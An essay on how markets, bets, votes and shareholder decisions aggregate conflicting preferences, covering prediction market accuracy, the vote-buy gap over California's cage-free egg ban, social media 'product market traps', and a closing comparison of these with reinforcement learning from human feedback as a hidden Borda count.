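Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, wanted a test that could show that a trade was bad, as well as one that could fail to show it was good. They told a story about the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who disagreed about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Each was 90 per cent sure he was right, so they bet $100. The only way to find out was to cut the pillow open, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain $35, but each also expected the other to lose $85.

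Under their test, an outcome is inefficient if, for every belief in the range between the parties' own, some other arrangement would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The pillow bet fails because, whoever is right, one could simply pay the other without destroying the pillow. The test doesn't always give an answer. If Bob thought the pillow was probably poisonous, the bet would be worthwhile on his beliefs, because destroying the pillow would protect people, but wasteful on Joe's.

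Neither test proves that adults shouldn't bet. Joe and Bob may have enjoyed it, and Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest asking them. The case for intervening is stronger when people bet with someone else's savings. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator asking a pension fund and an investment bank to name one belief under which both would gain from a deal. If they can't, one side's clients will probably pay for the other side's profit.

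### Do bets tell us anything useful?

A bet may also help people who don't take part in it. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60 per cent. Anyone can read the price for free, so the forecast is a public good. If the price of a flood contract rises, for example, town officials can start filling sandbags.

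Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared prediction market prices with poll-based forecasts in the month before the 2024 American election. They used Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always guessing 50 per cent scores 0.25. In the presidential race, Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and three other markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while three leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

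That race was a single event, so the scores mostly show that the markets leaned further towards Donald Trump, who won. Kalshi's lead over two of the models in 19 Senate races is better evidence. But in 24 House districts, where people had traded less than $250,000 in total, a poll-based model scored 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241 (lower is better). Kalshi supplied its own data for the study, but other results also favour the markets. Diercks, Katz and Wright, cited by Crane and Strumpf, found that Kalshi predicted inflation and unemployment figures at least as accurately as a standard survey of economists. InGame reports that bettors on Polymarket, a larger exchange that runs on cryptocurrency technology, were better than Wall Street analysts at predicting which companies would beat earnings expectations.

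In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 prices on Kalshi and found them informative, and more accurate as the event approached. But contracts on unlikely outcomes were overpriced, and people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60 per cent of their money. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices on political contracts were too close to 50 per cent. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports a study in which Polymarket got 67 per cent of its markets right, Kalshi 78 per cent, and the much smaller PredictIt 93 per cent. These percentages are hard to compare because an exchange that lists closer contests will get more of them wrong.

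Accuracy also doesn't show that a market has provided new information. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, points out that a market giving every sports team a 50 per cent chance of winning would be perfectly calibrated, because half of all teams win, but useless. A market is useful only if it predicts better than people could have without it.

Markets can forecast well without representing the public. Kalshi's election traders were 86 per cent male, and half were under 30. But traders who had made more than 100 trades accounted for 93 per cent of the money, and the side they took was unrelated to the politics of the places where they lived. A study of Polymarket described in The Jerusalem Post found that about 3 per cent of traders were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. Counting dollars instead of people can be a good way to forecast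 an election if well-informed people bet more, though it is a poor way to decide which patient sees a specialist.

Those people need someone to bet against. Scripps News' *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (2026) reports a survey with that result. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* describes an analysis of the November 2026 elections, in which the top 1 per cent of accounts took 91 per cent of the profits, about $23 million. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) argues that ordinary users often lose more than they would in traditional gambling.

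Bürgi and colleagues put the average return on a Kalshi contract at about minus 20 per cent, but this average gives a 5-cent contract the same weight as a 95-cent one. The average loss per dollar staked is only the fees, because one trader's loss is another's gain. Some of the losers may also feel that the fun was worth the money, as they might at a racecourse.

Still, the losses are part of how these markets work. If everyone were as careful as the observer of Mongin's urn, few people would bet against better-informed strangers, who would then have less reason to find things out. Whether the forecasts justify the losses depends on what people do with them. A good forecast of inflation or a flood could be very valuable, but it is harder to see who needs a better forecast of a football match, and Kalshi's trading rose sharply when it began taking bets on sport in January 2025. In Asterisk's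 *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), a self-described optimist notes that Google, Microsoft and the CIA have all tried running markets internally, though only on a small scale. A town that wants to know whether its river will flood could likewise subsidise a market, so that well-informed traders profit at the town's expense instead of Tom's.

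## Whether purchases reveal what people want for everyone

Bets can mislead because bettors disagree about the facts, but purchases can mislead even when everyone has the facts right, because shoppers decide only what goes into their own baskets. Economists infer what people want from what they buy, a method they call revealed preference. It works well for finding out whether a shopper prefers rye bread to white, but it may not show what she wants for farm animals or for everyone else in her town.

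### Eggs in the shop and on the ballot

In November 2018 Californians voted on Proposition 12, which set minimum living space for hens, pigs and calves and banned the sale of eggs from caged hens after 2021. It passed with 62.7 per cent of the vote (7,551,434 to 4,499,702), according to the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2018). Yet only about 14 per cent of the eggs that Californians ate were cage-free. Some people who buy eggs don't vote, but the gap is so large that many who voted for the ban must have been buying the eggs it outlawed.

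Researchers call this the vote-buy gap, and there are earlier cases. Malone and Lusk (2016), in *Putting the Chicken Before the Egg Price*, report that 63.5 per cent of Californian voters backed a measure against small cages in 2008, when less than a tenth of egg sales were cage-free or organic. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, report that Michigan voters approved compulsory deposits on drinks containers by 64 to 36 per cent in 1976, although less than 15 per cent of the beer containers they bought were returnable.

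The vote is an imperfect measure of support for cage-free eggs. Californians were also voting on veal and pork, and some may have cared more about calves than hens. Some No voters may have wanted a stricter law, even though a No vote would have kept the existing rules on space for hens, according to a voter guide from the California Secretary of State (2018). The opponents quoted in the guide complained that the measure was too weak because it allowed cages until 2022 and gave each hen only a square foot of space. They included animal campaigners from the Humane Farming Association and Friends of Animals, who wrote the official argument against the measure, according to UC Law SF's *Proposition Summary* (2018).

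### One shopper, two thresholds

Vukina and colleagues explain the gap without assuming anyone is confused or hypocritical. In their model, everyone buys a dozen eggs, and each person would pay some amount, possibly zero, to prevent the production of a dozen caged eggs. That amount doesn't depend on who eats the eggs, so the hens' welfare is a public good.

Suppose cage-free eggs cost $2 more, and 1,000 people, including Maria, buy caged ones.

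1. In the shop, switching costs Maria $2 and means one fewer dozen caged eggs. She switches only if she dislikes each caged dozen by more than $2.
2. In the voting booth, she is considering a ban that would also cost her $2 but would mean 1,000 fewer dozens. She supports it if she dislikes each caged dozen by more than $2 divided by 1,000, or $0.002.

If Maria's figure is one cent, she will buy caged eggs and vote to ban them. Switching on her own is worth one cent to her and costs her $2, while the ban is worth $10 to her and costs her the same $2. Anyone whose figure is between $0.002 and $2 will do the same.

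The model also predicts the size of the gap. Let *r* be the share of people who don't care about hens at all, and suppose everyone else's dislike is spread evenly between zero and some maximum *h*. When there are many buyers, the voting threshold is close to zero, so almost everyone who cares at all votes for the ban. The gap is then approximately

(1 − *r*) × (price premium) ÷ *h*

The average premium for cage-free eggs in California was $1.37 a dozen. If 37 per cent of people don't care and the rest would pay premiums ranging up to $1.80, the model predicts that 63 per cent will vote for a ban and 15 per cent will buy cage-free eggs, which is close to what happened. This is only weak support for the model, because anyone can choose its two unknown numbers to match the two known results.

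About 34 million Californians would be buying caged eggs, so the model also implies, absurdly, that someone who willingly pays $1 extra to avoid one caged dozen should value a statewide ban at $34 million. People who buy cage-free eggs must therefore care far more about the eggs they eat themselves than about everyone else's, or be paying for something else, such as taste. Even then, the explanation can hold, because a person who buys caged eggs would still gain from the ban if avoiding each of the other caged dozens were worth four millionths of a cent to them.

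This makes the vote a better measure of how many people care than of how much they care. Suppose 1,000 people each buy a dozen caged eggs. Of these, 600 would each pay $0.003 to prevent the sale of any one dozen, whoever buys it, and the other 400 don't care. A ban is then worth $3 to each of the 600 and costs everyone $2. It passes 600 to 400, although its supporters gain only $600 in total and its opponents lose $800. Voters in this model consider the harm to all the hens, but not what the ban costs other shoppers.

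### What the precincts show

To test the model, Vukina and colleagues matched votes to shop sales in 18,837 precincts, the small areas in which California counts votes. The gap between the two averaged 47 percentage points. As the model predicts, the gap was larger where cage-free eggs cost more relative to caged ones. It was smaller where more voters belonged to right-leaning parties, which the researchers used as a stand-in for people who don't care about hens. It was also smaller where incomes were more unequal, which they used as a stand-in for a wider spread of attitudes.

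Politics had by far the largest effect. The typical gap was about 11 points smaller where the share of right-leaning voters was one standard deviation (19 percentage points) higher. A one-standard-deviation rise in the price premium widened the gap by only about one point.

These results fit the public-good explanation, but they would fit most others too. If cage-free eggs cost more, fewer people will buy them, whatever their reasons for voting. And if conservatives are less likely to support the ban, the gap will be smaller in conservative areas even if everyone votes only to feel good about themselves. The best way to distinguish the theory from the others would be to test its prediction that the gap grows with the number of people a ban covers. Vukina and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't do this, because every precinct voted on the same statewide ban.

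### Voting on cookies

In a laboratory, researchers can vary the size of the group that votes. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (2019), Paul, Lusk and colleagues used real food and money to offer people a choice between a cookie made with caged eggs, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack with no animal products, and nothing. The participants then voted in groups of about five or about fifty on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie for their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

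In the basic version, about 80 per cent of those who had chosen the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it. So the gap isn't just a result of comparing different people, such as vegans who vote but never buy eggs and shoppers who never vote.

Ignorance explains part of the gap between votes and purchases. Malone and Lusk cite a survey in which consumers guessed on average that 37 per cent of eggs came from caged hens, when the true figure was over 90 per cent. Someone who thinks they already buy cage-free eggs might expect a ban to cost them nothing. But Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that even when the researchers told participants clearly which eggs were in each cookie, the share voting for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share of purchased snacks made with cage-free eggs.

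Another explanation is that voting lets people express a value at almost no expected cost. Suppose a ban would cost Tom $20 a year, and the chance that his vote decides the result is one in a million. Voting Yes then costs him two-thousandths of a cent a year on average, so he will do it if it makes him feel even slightly kinder. A vote is much more likely to decide the result in a small group. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, one person in a group of five decides the result 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent in a group of 51. If this explanation is right, the gap between how people vote and what they buy should be wider in larger groups.

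The public-good explanation also predicts a larger gap in larger groups, because a ban covers more cookies there. But the gap was larger in the small groups, and Paul and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence for either explanation.

This counts against Vukina and colleagues' model, but not decisively. If the more expensive cookie cost 50 cents more, the model's voting threshold would be 10 cents in a group of five and one cent in a group of fifty. Only people whose dislike fell between those amounts would change their vote, and there may have been few of them. A group of fifty is also a poor guide to an electorate of 12 million, where a single vote has almost no chance of changing the result. Still, neither theory explains why the gap went in the wrong direction.

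Lusk is left with the possibility that people have different preferences when they shop and when they vote, as Sagoff's distinction between consumers and citizens suggests. Lusk calls this explanation intellectually unsatisfying, and it is hard to test because it would fit almost any pattern of votes and purchases. The gap also isn't universal. Vukina and colleagues cite a Swedish survey in which people were no keener to ban genetically modified food than to avoid it themselves.

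Whatever its cause, the gap makes low sales of cage-free eggs poor evidence that people oppose a ban. But the cookie experiment is also a reason to be cautious about the vote. Once the cheaper cookie was gone, between 22 and 43 per cent of people who had bought a cookie bought nothing, depending on the version. Some voters may have supported the ban without thinking about what they would do when it passed.

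### What the ban costs

Vukina and Oh estimated in 2022 that Proposition 12 would raise the price of previously conventional eggs by 65 per cent and cost Californian households $72 million a year, or just under $10 a year for each person who voted Yes. If the ban is worth that much to those voters on average, its value covers the loss to households, but not the loss to shops and egg producers. The estimate comes from a simulation based on prices from 2015 to 2017 and does not include any benefit to the hens.

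The earlier rules, which took effect in 2015 and required larger cages, may have cost more. Malone and Lusk compared egg prices in California with those in the rest of the country and found that Californians were paying $0.48 to $1.08 more per dozen, or $400 million to $850 million a year in total. Their data covered only the first seven months, when bird flu was also disrupting the market. A later study by Conner Mullally and Lusk put the continuing loss at at least $25 million a year. These estimates are too far apart to say with confidence whether the rules were worth it to the people who voted for them.

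The costs also fall unevenly. Malone and Lusk cite a projection that large households with low incomes would lose the most, since they spend more of their money on eggs. Vukina and colleagues cite a study which found that the 2015 rules raised wholesale egg prices by 7 to 10 cents a dozen in other states, so people there were paying for a law they had no vote on.

The 2018 ban has survived so far. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it five to four in May 2023, after pork producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in other states. The federal government has since challenged California's egg law in a separate case. Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law* reports that by early October 2026, a federal judge had refused to dismiss that case but had let California appeal on whether the government was entitled to bring it. CBS News' *Judge tosses Trump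 administration's lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg production* reports that another judge dismissed a similar case against Michigan that month.

### Products that their users wish away

Someone who buys caged eggs at least prefers them, at that price, to the alternative. But people may use some products every day and still wish they didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this a product market trap and look for it on TikTok and Instagram.

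Economists usually measure what a product is worth to someone by asking how much they would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. That is the wrong comparison if being the only one without the product is unpleasant. A student who would be miserable as the only person not on TikTok will demand a large payment to leave, even if she would have been happier in a world without it.

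To separate the two, the researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students three questions about giving up an app for four weeks.

1. How much would you need to be paid to quit if everyone else stayed?
2. How much would you need to be paid if the other participating students at your university had also been asked to quit, in return for money?
3. Would you rather that all participating students, including you, quit or stayed, and how much would you pay or need to be paid for all of them to quit?

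The students had a reason to answer truthfully. In the first question, for example, a computer would pick a random payment, and a student chosen for the study could take part only if the payment was at least what they had asked for. Asking for too much could not raise the payment but could lose them a deal they wanted. For the third question, the researchers said they would pay the other students just enough to make up for quitting, so that students didn't have to worry about making others worse off.

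| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users needed when others were asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Average amount non-users would pay for users to quit | $65 | $39 |

The evidence of a trap is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Instagram users would pay $6 on average to be rid of it, but the median user would have to be paid about $10 to agree.

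Some students might dislike big technology companies or want their friends to look at their phones less. To check, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues put the same questions to 272 users of map apps such as Google Maps and Waze (*Product market traps in social media*, 2026). Those users valued the apps on both measures, and would have needed a substantial payment to agree to everyone losing them. Only 5 per cent of respondents said they would prefer a world without map apps, compared with 57 per cent for TikTok and 58 per cent for Instagram.

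The average answers about TikTok also show why users can't easily leave. For a student whose answers match those averages, we can set the value of nobody using the app at zero.

| | Others stay on TikTok | Others quit |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | −$24 | $39 |
| She quits | −$79 | $0 |

A student is better off staying whatever the others do, by $55 if they stay and by $39 if they quit. But if they all stay, each is $24 worse off than if they had all quit. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An informal agreement to quit together would probably fail, because each student would do best by staying while the others quit.

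This striking result depends on taking answers about an unusual offer at face value. The researchers would carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, which they never did. Bursztyn and colleagues concede that their instructions, which made the deactivation sound likely, came close to deception. Students in the Instagram and Maps studies put its chances at about 45 per cent on average, and those who thought it more likely were no more eager to keep the app.

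The students were not typical of social media users either. They were all American undergraduates, and 72 per cent of the users were women. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users whom the researchers approached agreed to take part in a study that might ask them to quit. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. This suggests that the study overstates the share of students who feel trapped, but that many of those who refused feel trapped too.

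Sixty per cent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to quit, but only 33 per cent said they would rather live in a world without it. Perhaps some of those who would pay wanted a month's break with their classmates rather than a permanent ban. If so, the experiment is better evidence for a phone-free month on campus than for abolishing TikTok.

The researchers also asked users who wished an app did not exist why they still used it. The most common reason was fear of missing out, which 40 per cent of the TikTok users and 76 per cent of the Instagram users mentioned. A third of the TikTok users mentioned addiction, which is a different problem because a person can be addicted to something that nobody else uses.

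Other products may work the same way. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, 44 per cent of people who owned a luxury brand's products said they would prefer a world without that brand, and 91 per cent of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every two years instead of every year. The respondents had no money at stake, so their answers are weaker evidence.

If traps like these are common, a company can gain customers by making life worse for everyone else. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones showing messages from Android phones in green, which marks out people who don't have an iPhone. This may sell iPhones without making them more useful. The 2026 policy brief argues that regulators should pay particular attention to features that make people afraid of being left out. But banning or limiting one app may do less than regulators hope, because some users may move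 to a different trap. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues found that students who agreed to cut their TikTok and Instagram use together spent more time on other social apps than people in earlier experiments who had quit alone.

### Can ethical shoppers close the gap?

If Maria wants fewer caged hens, she could buy as if the ban had already passed. Some people do this, and economists have asked what would happen if many more did. *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) studies shoppers who care about the harm their purchases cause and think carefully about the consequences of changing them.

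Their main finding is that the market works against such shoppers. When Maria stops buying caged eggs, demand falls and the price slips by a tiny amount. Other people then buy slightly more, which undoes part of what she achieved. Kaufmann and colleagues call this dampening. If *s* measures how strongly production responds to the price and *d* measures how strongly other people's purchases respond, then each dozen that Maria gives up reduces production by

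*s* ÷ (*s* + *d*)

of a dozen. If the two are equal, she achieves only half of what she might have expected. The price change is too small for anyone to notice, but it affects every buyer, so its total effect is as large as her own purchase or a sizeable part of it.

Suppose each caged dozen does $1 of harm, and every shopper weighs that harm as heavily as a $1 loss of her own. A shopper who understands dampening knows that giving up a dozen prevents only 50 cents' worth of harm, so she will still buy a dozen that is worth 60 cents more to her than its price. Everyone else reasons the same way, and they all buy more than they would if a tax added the full $1 to the price. The outcome falls short of what they want even though they all take the harm fully into account.

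This gives some support to the traders in the vaccine experiments who thought somebody else would make the trade if they didn't. In an ordinary market, their excuse is partly true but seldom completely true.

Dampening also affects which policies work well alongside ethical shoppers. If the government caps caged-egg production and farmers always produce up to the cap, any eggs Maria gives up will go to someone else, so she has no reason to hold back. Under a tax, her restraint still does some good.

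Kaufmann and colleagues ran a survey to find out whether people think like this. Most respondents did care mainly about consequences, and on average they expected some dampening, but many expected none. Those people overestimate what they achieve by holding back, so they will hold back more than the theory predicts. This misunderstanding can improve the outcome when only one product is involved, but it may make things worse when there are several. If Maria switches to cage-free eggs, for example, their price rises a little, which may lead another shopper to switch back to caged ones.

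Ethical shopping does even less to fix a product market trap. The average TikTok user would have to give up an app worth $55 to her to make her classmates feel very slightly less left out. A ban avoids both problems because it applies to everyone at once, so nobody is left to buy what others give up. But it also takes the choice away from people who don't share the majority's values.

### Selling shares or voting them

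Shareholders can influence a company by selling their shares in protest, which economists call exit, or by keeping them and voting on what the company does, which economists call voice. In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compared the two in a model where investors care at least slightly about the people a company harms.

Exit, or selling shares in protest, has much the same problem as ethical shopping. Suppose the paper mill on the river could spend £10 million on cleaning up and prevent £15 million of damage to people downstream. If ethical investors sell their shares, the price drops until less scrupulous investors buy them. The mill's managers will clean up only if the protest has lowered the company's value by more than £10 million. If others are happy to hold the extra shares, the fall may be much smaller. So exit achieves the best outcome only if nearly everyone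 cares a great deal.

Voting changes the calculation, as it did with eggs. Suppose Tom owns one hundred-thousandth of the mill and cares about other people's gains and losses only 1 per cent as much as his own. If his vote decides the matter, cleaning up will cost him £100. Other people will gain about £5 million, after subtracting the other shareholders' lost profit. One per cent of that is £50,000, so he votes to clean up.

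If the clean-up would prevent only £8 million of damage, Tom will vote against it, since other people would lose more than they gained. That makes his vote a better guide than that of an egg voter who ignores what a ban costs other shoppers. Broccardo and colleagues showed that if most investors are even slightly responsible and none has too much at stake in one company, a shareholder vote leads to the best outcome overall. The vote fails if most investors are selfish, but selling shares still does some good in that case.

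The result depends heavily on shareholders having small stakes. Someone who owns 30 per cent of the mill loses £3 million if it cleans up. If she cares about others as much as Tom does, the gain to everyone else is worth only £80,000 to her, so she votes No. The largest shareholders have the most votes and also the most reason to vote for profit.

Real shareholders also face practical obstacles. Many own shares through funds that vote on their behalf, and those who vote themselves can vote only on proposals that reach the ballot. Shareholders may not know, or may disagree about, how much damage a company does. Some companies have no outside shareholders, and in others the founder can outvote them. At Meta, which owns Instagram, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes.

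Even in a perfect shareholder vote, people would have votes in proportion to the shares they own, whereas each Californian had one vote on Proposition 12. A student who wishes Instagram didn't exist but owns no shares in Meta would have no vote, so her wishes would affect the result only to the extent that shareholders cared about them.

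## How AI training combines conflicting preferences, and how that compares with markets

Companies that train chatbots also have to combine conflicting preferences. Some people want blunt medical advice and others want gentle advice, but a company may train a single model to answer them all. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps.

1. People compare two answers to the same question and say which they prefer.
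2. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, so that the answers people tend to prefer score higher.
3. The company trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

The second step usually assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer *y* to answer *z* depends only on the gap between their scores, *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*):

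chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))))

If two answers have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers one to the other is 50 per cent. If one scores 1 point higher, the chance that a person prefers it is about 73 per cent. The method fits one set of scores for everybody, so it treats disagreement as noise around a common opinion. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people really want different things, fitting the scores amounts to holding a vote.

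### A hidden Borda count

Halpern and colleagues show that if a developer had unlimited comparisons and could give each answer any score, the scores would rank the answers by Borda count, which here means the chance that a random person prefers an answer to a randomly drawn rival. With the best-fitting scores, the average chance of winning that the scores predict for each answer equals its actual average. A higher score always implies a higher chance of winning, so answers that win more often must have higher scores.

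For example, suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

- A beats B with 60 per cent of people and C with 60 per cent. That adds up to 1.2 over two rivals, or a 60 per cent chance against a random one.
- B beats A with 40 per cent of people and C with everyone. That adds up to 1.4, or a 70 per cent chance.
- C beats A with 40 per cent of people and never beats B, so its chance is 20 per cent.

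B gets the highest score, although 60 per cent of people prefer A to B. The fitted scores imply that about 58 per cent prefer B.

This isn't obviously a bad result. Nobody ranks B last, while 40 per cent rank A last. B wins under any points system in which a second place is worth more than one-third as much as a first place, so most of the students in Ambuehl and Bernheim's experiment would probably have chosen it too. Critics of the Borda count usually complain that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

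The third step can magnify a small lead. If the chatbot originally gave the three answers equally often, light training would make it give B 51 per cent of the time and A 38 per cent. With training ten times as strong, it would give B 95 per cent of the time, and the majority would rarely see the answer they like best.

Developers could handle the same disagreement in other ways.

| Method | How it works | Result |
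|---|---|---|
| Standard training, pushed hard | Fit scores to everyone's comparisons | B nearly always |
| Majority labels | Replace each set of comparisons with the majority's verdict, then fit scores | A nearly always |
| Nash learning | Find the mix of answers that no other mix beats on average | A always |
| Random person | Pick someone at random and give their favourite answer | A 60 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent |

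According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take majority verdicts just to clean up their data. In this example, doing so changes the winner. Nash learning differs most from the other methods when majorities cycle, as they did over the town's empty plot. It would then choose the park, housing and the farm a third of the time each, instead of breaking the cycle arbitrarily.

### Near-duplicates and unanimous losers

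B wins only because the answers include C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. This is how the Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition. The problem is worse for chatbots than for elections because chatbots write the candidate answers and often produce the same answer in several wordings.

Suppose the sample contains four wordings of A, and people are evenly split over which wording is best. Each version of A now beats the other three half the time, and B and C 60 per cent of the time, so it wins 54 per cent of the time on average. B beats the four versions of A 40 per cent of the time and C always, so it wins 52 per cent of the time on average. A has overtaken B, although nobody's preferences have changed.

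One remedy is to give each answer less weight when the sample contains similar ones, so that four wordings of A would count roughly as one. But someone has to decide which answers are similar. "See a doctor" and "see a doctor today" differ by only one word, but that word could matter a great deal to a patient.

Real reward models also can't give every answer the score that fits best. They score answers by their features, so changing one answer's score changes others. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a simple reward model can therefore score one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other. The scores that best fit all the comparisons together may get a unanimous one wrong. An ideal competitive market never leaves people with an outcome when they would all prefer another feasible one, so training can do worse on this point than the market of economic theory.

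### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Suppose 60 people would each gain 0.1 from getting answer A instead of B, and 40 would each gain 0.9 from B instead of A. B is better in total, by 36 to 6. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins by 60 to 40, just as it would if the sizes of the gains were swapped.

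People's hesitation gives some clue to how much they care, since someone who barely cares will sometimes pick the other answer. The more decisively people choose, the weaker this clue becomes. Distortion measures the possible loss in welfare, as the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare a method delivers in the worst case. When *η*, which measures how decisively people choose, is large, standard training has a distortion of at least about *η*. Nash learning keeps it to about half of *η*, the lowest any method can guarantee with one comparison per person. This guarantee limits how bad the outcome can be, but Nash learning would still choose A with the 100 people above.

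Halpern and colleagues describe studies in which researchers learn much more about people's preferences by asking each person slightly more. If each person makes only one comparison, a population in which nobody cares looks the same as one split into two equally large, passionate camps. A second comparison from each person lets researchers tell the two populations apart under fairly mild assumptions. How long someone takes to choose may also show how strongly they feel.

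The distortion results also depend on an interpersonal comparison, because they assume that everyone's welfare runs from 0 to 1 on the same scale.

### Limiting the harm to any one person

A developer may care about who loses as well as the total. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues make this easier to control by summarising everything a model does as a short list of numbers, called its impact. Each number measures how far the model's choices lean towards one feature of an answer.

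Suppose a model leans towards detail by 0.3 and towards bluntness by 0.1. Maria gives detail a weight of 2 and bluntness a weight of −1, so her welfare is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Tom's weights are −1 and 1, so his welfare is −0.2. A model that chose between answers at random would give everyone a welfare of 0, so Tom would be better off with that model.

In this "impact space", each person's welfare is a weighted sum, and the average of any two achievable impacts is also achievable. A developer can therefore use standard methods to find the model with the highest total welfare that leaves nobody below a chosen floor. Maximising a weighted total, with extra weight on the people the floor protects, would give the same solution. Negishi showed that a competitive market also maximises a weighted total, but its weights follow from what people own.

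Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Standard training left some of them worse off than random choice would have, as did maximising total welfare and following a randomly chosen person. A floor on each person's welfare prevented this harm but lowered average welfare, mainly because accommodating a small number of people's preferences left everyone else worse off.

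They also proved that, under their assumptions, standard training has the same effect on each person's welfare as a model that answers each question by picking one of the people who supplied the comparisons and copying that person's choice. So when a company recruits those people, it decides how much each group counts, even if it never thinks of this as a decision about fairness.

How well the method works depends on how well its list of features describes what people care about. The method also leaves open who should set the floor, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call a question of governance.

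### Selling different answers to different people

A market could avoid the contest between A and B by selling A to the 60 per cent of people who prefer it and B to the rest, so that everyone gets their first choice. AI companies can do something similar by training separate reward models for different groups, or by estimating one person's tastes from a few comparisons. Halpern and colleagues warn that this may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

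Separate versions don't help when everyone has to live with the same decision, as with the river. Two of the datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied cover such decisions: who should receive a donated kidney and which charities should receive surplus food.

When a company can afford to build only one version of a product, some people's preferences also have to win out over others', and the choice depends on how much people would pay. Suppose 60 people would pay £5 a month for version A, 40 would pay £20 a month for version B, and nobody would pay for the version they like less. The company would build B, because it would bring in £800 a month and A only £300. Those 40 people may need the product more, or they may just be richer. AI training gives a rich person's comparison no more weight than a poor person's, but it leaves out people whom the company never asks.

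Markets and AI training can also both neglect bystanders. If a landlord pays for a chatbot that writes intimidating letters, the tenants who receive them are not customers. During training, the people who compare draft letters might rate a cruel one lower, but only if they care about tenants or the company tells them to.

### Is a market a misaligned optimiser?

Some writers reverse the comparison and describe markets in the language of AI safety. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, a Substack essay, begins with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI built to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. The essay argues that capitalism has a similar flaw because it optimizes for what consumers will pay for, which is close to human flourishing but not the same.

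Its main example is OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma marketed aggressively while playing down the risk of addiction. Purdue could not have done so much harm alone. Doctors prescribed the drug, pharmacies kept filling the prescriptions, and consultants at McKinsey suggested paying distributors a rebate for each customer who overdosed. They all stood to gain from selling something people would pay for, so they didn't need to conspire.

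The essay treats capitalism's misalignment as preferable to the ignorance of central planners. In the Soviet Union, for example, drivers struggled to replace stolen windscreen wipers, partly because planners lacked the scattered knowledge that Hayek described.

One reader replied that the essay misidentifies the problem. Markets are supposed to supply what people want and will pay for, and in the opioid crisis they did so very efficiently. In this reader's view, the suppliers were "too well aligned with consumer preferences", and the problem is that people often want things that are bad for them.

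The reader judges the market by people's preferences, while the essay's standard is their welfare. But the reader's reply is weak for OxyContin, because Purdue had misled people about what they were buying, and stronger for a product whose dangers are well known, such as cigarettes.

Buchanan would have objected to this comparison, since he denied that a market has any goal. But companies have goals, and they can end up pursuing those instead of what their customers wanted. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes how this happens in social media. A user wants meaningful connection, which the recommendation system measures as engagement. The company reports daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each measure is a reasonable proxy for the one before, but all three go up when a person scrolls all night and feels lonelier.

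More capable AI could make this worse. The essay points out that companies have had to rely on employees, who sometimes refuse to do harmful things. *Full-Stack Alignment* adds that companies and governments have reason to invest in people because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this reason will weaken if AI does most of the work.

### What if AI gives consumers exactly what they want?

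Another worry is that solving the technical problem of alignment, so that AI does just what its users ask, would mostly multiply ordinary consumption. People spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends, and relatively little on helping strangers. An AI that obeys them is like extra wealth, so they will probably use it for the same things. Companies will also find it easier to sell an assistant that works for its owner than one that works for humanity.

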